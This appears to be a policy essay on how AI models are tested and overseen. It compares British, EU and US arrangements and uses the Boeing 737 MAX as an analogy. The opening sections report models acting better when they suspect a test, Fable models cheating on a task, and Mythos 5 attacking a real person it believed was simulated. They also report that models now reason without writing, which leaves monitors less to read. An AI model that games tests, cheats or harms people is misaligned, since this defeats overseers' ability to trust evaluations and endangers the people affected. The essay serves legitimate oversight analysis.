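A behavioural test is meant to predict what a model will do in ordinary use. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share q of the test runs, misbehaves at rate a in those runs, and misbehaves at rate b in the others. The testers observe only the overall rate, r:

r = qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of cases (q = 96%) and behaves perfectly in all of them (a = 0). An observed misbehaviour rate of 1% then means that the model misbehaves in 25% of the cases where it does not suspect a test (b = 25%).

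More runs of the same test would not help much. After 1,000 runs without a bad action, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of bad actions. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect one. The upper bound for that behaviour is about 7%, and even those 40 runs may be unusual cases.

The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 acted differently because it suspected a test. A model can consider that it is being tested, dismiss the idea, and act as it would have anyway. Under Anthropic's guidance, its models may point out a suspected test but should behave the same whether or not they are being tested. Testers therefore need to know how much the suspicion changes what the model does.

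Some evidence suggests that evaluation awareness changes models' behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The company's August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) had listed as a limit of its assessment that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

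*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly in a small independent experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 had a tempting way to cheat on a task and did so in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But the method takes little work, and an AI authority could require it for every important behavioural test.

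A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked a real person partly because it had reasoned that the person was simulated. Testers therefore can't correct their results by assuming that every model behaves better when it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. That seems right, since a model that makes this mistake in a laboratory can also make it when deployed in a bank.

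Tests of ability are less affected. A model that writes a working attack on a browser has shown that it can, whatever it inferred about its situation. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used its full ability.

Regulators have met this problem before with cars. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use, usually by having a second AI model review the first one's actions and written reasoning.

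Unfortunately, AISI's December study found that monitoring is getting harder too. The main finding of *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) is that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Some of the same researchers had warned of this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts.

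In one experiment, the researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. As models work out more without writing, monitors have less reasoning to read. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for harmful acts that need long reasoning or are hard to hide, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

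### Seventeen days without new models

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access, though it gave access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

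Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

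The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October. AISI went on to test Mythos 5.2 before its release. The interruption did little lasting damage, but AISI had done nothing to cause it and had no legal power to end it. The companies had a strong reason to comply, because the US government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. An American request to keep a model from AISI may therefore influence companies more than any promise they have made to the British government.

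This dependence could also affect what AISI publishes, because it has a reason to be gentle about a company's current model when it needs the company's consent to test the next one. AISI's reports on cheating and on the Mythos 5 incident suggest that it has mostly resisted this pressure, though outsiders cannot see what it has left out.

### What ministers can change

Ministers decide what AISI works on. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and threats to national security. The government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower focus is as defensible as the one the US adopted four months later. But people who worry about unfair decisions on loans or benefits lost a possible investigator through a ministerial announcement, without a vote in Parliament.

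AISI's closeness to ministers also gives it influence that the American centre lacks. Transformer notes that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published it the next day (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). British ministers are therefore likely to hear AISI's findings, but they have no specific power to stop a release in response.

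### Britain's other standards bodies

Britain divides the rest of the work among older organisations. The government-owned National Physical Laboratory does the measurement science, as NIST's laboratories do. The British Standards Institution (BSI), an independent company with a royal charter, publishes standards and represents Britain on international committees. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), a non-profit company, checks the competence of laboratories and certifiers and is the only national accreditation body the government recognises. Private firms do most of the testing and certification.

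This division separates tasks that can conflict, such as writing a rule and selling certificates of compliance with it. The separation is incomplete because BSI also has a business that certifies companies. BSI has published ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and in 2025 it added a standard for the firms that audit companies against it. These standards deal with a company's procedures, so a certificate does not mean that a particular model is safe.

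AISI is outside this system. It knows more than the others about testing frontier models, but no British Standard turns its tests into requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help write the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS approve the firms that meet them. They acknowledge that this goes beyond AISI's present role as a research body and would need a political decision. The arrangement would give AISI's methods some force without making AISI a regulator. But UKAS could only confirm that a firm carries out the tests properly, and evaluation awareness raises doubts about the tests themselves.

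### The argument over a statute

The incidents of summer 2026 made Parliament impatient with voluntary arrangements. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to ask the AI minister whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. She also asked which incidents companies had to report (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. In October Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

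The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its own inquiry on 13 October. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and immediately put their evidence to current representatives of four developers. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members also asked the companies how they work with AISI, whose officials appeared last.

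The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), followed on 18 November. It praises AISI but notes that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models or reports of incidents, nor does it settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including no legal right of access, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. It also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. AISI would inform that decision but not make it, a role much like NIST's in face recognition.

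On 30 November Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an agreement. Business Quarter reported in December that he had indicated the agreement should come before a British AI bill.

His strongest argument is that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release its models there later or not at all. A British law would also be little use if the US government ordered an American company not to share a model. But an international agreement may take years, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that such an agreement needs both the United States and China.

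Parliament could pass a narrow law without waiting for them. The law could set out AISI's purpose, so that a minister could not change it by announcement, and protect AISI's right to publish. It could also require companies that sell AI in Britain to report serious incidents there, and let AISI test any model already on sale in the country without the developer's permission, with the safeguards switched off where necessary. This power would not replace testing before release, and the US government could still obstruct its use with export controls.

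## European AI standards: private drafting with legal effect

Unlike Britain, the European Union can give private AI standards legal effect. It has given private standards this role since 1985 for products such as toys and lifts, and its AI Act of 2024 extends the method to AI. Legislators set broad requirements, private committees write detailed standards, and the law presumes that a company following those standards meets the requirements. The committees have been so late that in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties their standards were meant to explain.

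### From a vague duty to a presumption

The AI Act puts heavy duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Developers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act gives no figure for accuracy, so a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants cannot tell from the law how many good candidates the program may wrongly reject.

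To fill in such details, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC. These are private associations of the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including Britain's BSI. The national bodies appoint experts to a committee that drafts the standard. Anyone can comment on the draft in a public enquiry, and the national bodies normally hold a final vote. The Commission then checks the text against the law and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the *Official Journal*, the EU's gazette.

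From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method, but it must then prove that the method satisfies the law, which is usually harder and more expensive. A company that follows NIST's voluntary AI framework gets no such presumption under US federal law.

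European Commission staff review each AI standard against a checklist. According to the Commission, the criteria include clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that others can reproduce. Reproducible tests are hard to achieve when an AI model may behave differently because it detects signs of a test.

### When a developer may check its own product

Some products need a check by a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has approved for work under a particular EU law. Many others do not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the details in July 2026. The main rules are now these:

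| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The developer |
| Listed uses of biometrics, such as face recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise usually a notified body |
| Safety component of a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires. If that law lets manufacturers who follow standards check themselves, they must also have applied standards covering all the Act's requirements for the AI |

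Nobody outside the company has to examine the hiring program before it goes on sale, though a national authority can inspect it later. The company checks its own work, probably against a standard that people from its industry helped to write, so the wording of the standard is very important. For biometrics, a finished standard also lets a company avoid an outside check, which gives the industry a reason to want standards that are easy to meet.

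### JTC 21 misses its deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. The standards were due in April 2025, but JTC 21 missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

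Two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled out relying on ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, because its concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. A company using an ordinary management standard looks mainly at risks to its own goals, whereas the Act is about risks to other people.

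In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up standards development by publishing drafts that did well in the public enquiry without a final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "exceptional and temporary" and promised to deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A standard could therefore gain legal effect before anyone corrected a serious flaw found during the enquiry. The first standard seems to have had its vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records the close of a formal approval vote on 11 June 2026.

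That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a developer organises its work. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the *Official Journal*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in declaring that "This standard changes everything". A company can now be presumed to have good procedures, but it still has no harmonised standard for judging whether its hiring program is accurate enough.

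JTC 21 has 18 published documents and 35 in development, according to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government quality portal. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. The important standards are still drafts. The risk management standard went out for enquiry in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The cybersecurity standard entered its enquiry the same month and is due for publication on 12 January 2027 (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*). The logging standard is due on 30 May 2027 (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*).

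### How the delay changed the law

The duties for the listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the start to the availability of standards, with final dates in case the standards were not ready. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The resulting law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of a year. The European Union's stated reasons for the delay include the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

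It made little sense to enforce duties that companies had no agreed way to meet. But a private committee's lateness helped to postpone a law passed by Parliament, and some of the committee's members work for companies that would have had to comply. That creates a bad incentive, even if no one stalled on purpose.

The new dates are tight as well. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the logging standard appears on schedule and its review takes as long, developers will have it around the start of September 2027, three months before they have to comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gained the EU time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but a supporter of strict rules could make the same point about the delay.

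Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late or inadequate, and these also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it was not planning to use this power and preferred to fill gaps with guidance. That keeps the industry's cooperation, but the power is unlikely to speed up the standards if the Commission says it has no plans to use it.

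### Who sits on the committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, reported that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The Commission cites a survey that JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness began two months later, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

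The two results may be closer than they look. A self-employed consultant could be counted as a consultant in the first and as an independent in the second, and the survey covers only those who answered it. Outsiders can't check this, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from its meetings, unless it is in the official minutes or they have consent.

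A headcount also doesn't measure how much time each person can give, and employees of large companies can give more, as they can on American committees. A multinational can have employees in several national delegations too.

The EU funds some representation for weaker interests in standard-setting. According to the European Commission, its average annual grants are €1.37 million for consumers' representatives (ANEC), €833,000 for environmental groups (ECOS), €366,000 for trade unions (ETUC) and €1.65 million for small businesses (SBS). That is about €4.2 million a year for standards of every kind, of which AI is a small part. The Commission's evaluation found that the money covers most of these groups' costs, but that the long process and the cost of taking part remain obstacles.

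These groups have influence in JTC 21. SBS leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ANEC's experts helped with EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ECOS mostly follows the work. But the national standards bodies cast the votes, so a consumer group that loses an argument in the committee has to win over those bodies one by one.

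### Engineers and fundamental rights

In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the real rule-making under the AI Act would happen in standardisation. The objection is that some of the choices are not technical. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that CEN and CENELEC must make broader discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights.

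Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply through the hiring program, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. If the program shortlists all the qualified people and nobody else, it treats equally qualified people alike but selects 50% of one group and 30% of the other. If it shortlists 40 from each group, the selection rates are equal, but it rejects ten qualified people from the first group and accepts ten unqualified people from the second. A developer cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness here. The "qualified" label may itself come from biased records, which is one reason someone might prefer equal selection rates.

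A committee that tells developers to report one of these measures has partly chosen between them. It could require both and leave the choice to the developer, but then the standard would not settle much. As with the thresholds in face recognition, engineers can work out the consequences of each measure but have no special authority to choose between them.

The Commission and the standards bodies have a reasonable reply to part of this. Turning legal requirements into tests requires people who build AI, and companies are the main users of the resulting standards. The Commission rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI developer. CEN and CENELEC add that the public enquiry is open to everyone and that they have publicized the AI work more than usual, through a website and a newsletter that had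 about 500 subscribers. Member states and the European Parliament can also object formally to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

This is a good case for including industry in the drafting, but it doesn't explain why the public may not know which companies are involved. A developer's employee could disclose their employer and still take part.

### James Elliott: a private text becomes law

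The EU Court of Justice decided in 2016 that harmonised standards have legal effect, although private organisations write them. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had bought crushed stone for the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which can swell, and the floors cracked. Elliott repaired the building for about €1.5 million and sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt. The case partly concerned a European standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a privately written text.

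The Court held that it could. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the *Official Journal*, because products that meet the standard get a presumption of conformity. The judges also relied on the Commission's control over the process, from requesting the standard to publishing its reference. The ruling did not make such standards compulsory, and national law still determined whether the supplier had broken its contract.

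A public authority that gives private criteria this kind of force therefore has to take some responsibility for them. In January 2025, the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the technical content of AI standards, though it could review them and refuse to endorse them. Later, in answer to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it accepted a duty of "detailed monitoring". Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. The Commission still maintains that it may not interfere in a standard's technical substance if the standard satisfies the law.

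That distinction is hard to apply to an "appropriate" level of accuracy, because an official cannot decide whether an error rate satisfies the law without understanding how the committee measured it. The Commission plans to have its own AI specialists do these reviews instead of the outside consultants it can use for other standards. Those specialists need to be skilled enough to reject a bad text, which NIST's staff failed to do with Dual_EC_DRBG.

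### Public.Resource.Org: free access to the law

CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and the income helps pay for their work. In 2018 two non-profits, the American Public.Resource.Org, which puts legal texts online, and the Irish Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards. Three were about chemicals in toys and one was about nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal.

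The Court of Justice overturned that decision in March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. People must be able to find out what the law requires of a product, and a parent who suspects that a toy is dangerous may need the standard to prove it. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

The ruling does not put every standard online for free. iTeh Standards lists EN 18286 for sale, but readers can ask the Commission for a free copy. American law has moved in a similar direction. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org could post private standards that agencies had written into regulations, because its non-commercial copying was fair use.

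An authority whose criteria have legal force should therefore expect to publish them and to fund the drafting some other way. Secret test questions are a harder case, which the Court did not have to consider. Even if the authority published its method and pass mark, a company that failed could argue that its compliance with the law depended on the questions, and that it had a right to see them.

### What remains closed

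The Commission reads the 2024 ruling narrowly. It argues that a draft standard has no legal effect before its reference appears in the *Official Journal*, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing minutes or experts' contributions. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, pointed out in April 2026 that the Court had not ruled on minutes, agendas or lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)).

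Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the substance of their work, but encouraged it to press them for more transparency. The Ombudsman can only recommend, so the Commission will decide whether to press them.

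The European Commission has proposed a new law to replace the 2012 regulation on European standardisation. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. Legislators could use the new law to require standards bodies to publish experts' employers and meeting minutes whenever a standard will have legal effect. American consensus rules already call for openness and balance among participants, but outsiders can't judge a committee's balance if its members' employers are confidential.

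### The Code of Practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under a separate part of the AI Act. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It uses a Code of Practice instead. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead its drafting, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

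Work on the general-purpose AI code of practice began in September 2024. More than 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the experts published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. They missed their legal deadline by two months but finished in less than ten months. By contrast, the first AI standard gained legal effect almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. The experts did not need agreement from 34 national bodies, and their names were public. However, model developers had their own workshops with the experts, and lobbying watchdogs complained that this gave the companies privileged access.

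By August 2025, 26 companies and organisations had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on that first list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way.

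The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must report their assessments to the AI Office, and serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which is also a weakness of NIST's framework, but here a regulator reads the criteria and can challenge them.

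The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A company can rely on it to demonstrate compliance but gets no presumption of conformity. Some of its wording still needs explaining. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The study separates four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and giving independent assurance. It includes a detailed checklist for companies.

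### The AI Office's powers

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Through the AI Office, it can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

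The AI Office can demand access to a model on sale in Europe and fine a developer that refuses. Neither the American testing centre nor Britain's institute has these powers. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from the British testers, the institute had no power to compel access. The AI Office does not approve models before release, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

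Four months is too short a record to show how firmly the Office will use these powers. Investigations take time, and a company facing a large fine will probably go to court. The Office will also be busier, because the Omnibus put it in charge of many AI products that companies build on their own models, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks it to act on one of these products, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. In the Omnibus, the European Union called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise to do this work, but left the funding to the ordinary budget negotiations.

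## Private assessors: the Boeing 737 MAX and plans for AI auditors

European law lets most developers of high-risk AI check their own products. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees act on the agency's behalf, so an engineer paid by Boeing can approve part of a Boeing design for the government. This arrangement became notorious after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. An AI authority would probably have to delegate work too, and several plans for private AI auditors already exist.

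### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA approves an airliner's design with a type certificate, and each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. Congress has long allowed the FAA to delegate parts of both certifications. Under the older system, the FAA chose individual engineers at the manufacturer, who reported directly to the agency. Since 2009 Boeing has run its own certification unit under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing picked and managed the unit's members, and the FAA supervised the unit.

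The FAA delegates mainly because of cost and expertise. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also know Boeing's aircraft better than any official can. The system had seemed to work, too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of American and foreign aviation experts, notes that only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years.

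But the FAA's Boeing office had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, to supervise the roughly 1,500 members of Boeing's unit, or about 32 for each FAA employee.

### MCAS and its single sensor

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. Boeing also wanted pilots of those aircraft to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training.

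Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back, MCAS could reset and push the nose down again.

The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. One false reading could therefore set it off.

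Boeing could justify this design because of how it had classified the danger. Under the FAA's rules, a "major" failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" one must happen less than about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it.

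Suppose that a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours. One sensor is then just good enough for a major failure. If MCAS had needed both sensors to agree, and they failed independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour would have been

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

which is low enough even for a catastrophic failure. The choice of one sensor or two thus depended heavily on an assumption about how fast pilots react.

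### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, while federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records that four of the delegated employees knew about this test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing had no legal duty to report it.

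In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because they feared that calling it a new function would mean "greater certification and training impact". A delegated employee agreed to the plan. In 2015 another asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a delegated employee also raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the employee did not pass them to the FAA.

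Hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who granted the request learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance report didn't mention that they had switched it off.

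A new crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

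### What the inquiries found

The Joint Authorities panel found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and that they "had inadequate awareness" of MCAS (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2019). The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA engineers also struggled to balance their own certification work with supervising Boeing's.

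In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, while it was seeking certification for the MAX, 39% of the delegated staff who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The figures do not show how many gave in to the pressure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report that published them, but the inspector general also found that Boeing's unit did not ensure its members' independence.

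The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. This is more troubling than a violation would have been, because another authority could copy the process faithfully and get the same result. The Joint Authorities panel warned that as systems become more complex, compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

### What delegation did and did not cause

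Delegation was damaging in this case. It put people with a duty to the FAA under Boeing's managers and allowed important information to stop before it reached the FAA. It also left the agency with too few specialists who knew the aircraft well enough to ask about the missing information.

Other failures had little to do with delegation. Boeing chose the single sensor and was rushing to compete with a new Airbus. Under rules for updating old designs, the FAA judged parts of the MAX by older standards, and it accepted Boeing's argument that a modern system for prioritising cockpit warnings would be impractical and too expensive. FAA officials themselves approved the change to the manual. After the Lion Air crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, yet the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked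 on the software. The repair and the missing log entry also contributed.

Taking work back from a company doesn't guarantee independence either. In December 2020 the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the MAX's recertification.

Even if FAA employees had done all the certification work, they would have depended on Boeing's description of MCAS and used the same guidance about pilots, so they might still have missed the fault. Delegation made the bad design harder for the government to notice, but did not create it.

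### Boeing gets its powers back

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often it could activate, which addressed the first two safety issues listed by the FAA (2021). In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve new delegates individually and review assumptions about pilots before delegating approval of critical features. Managers who interfere with delegates face penalties.

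AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) attributes much of the delay in approving the smallest MAX to these new legal requirements. The largest MAX, which has an improved angle-of-attack system, followed in October after nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Boeing (2026).

The FAA took over the final check on each MAX in 2019 and on each 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years, and that September the FAA and Boeing began doing the final checks in alternate weeks. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that both reached similar findings and that the FAA returned the checks to Boeing in July 2026. Comparing a delegate's work with the government's is a good idea, but Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison and had a strong reason to be careful during it.

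The decision has some justification. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA was doing the final checks on every new MAX at the time, so its inspectors had cleared that aircraft. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, now wants inspectors to spend more time finding defects earlier in production. An AI authority that only tests finished models could similarly miss mistakes a company made during training.

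### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. California and New York have similar disclosure laws but do not require audits, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

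The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. An outside firm with several clients is more independent than a Boeing employee, but it can still lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report.

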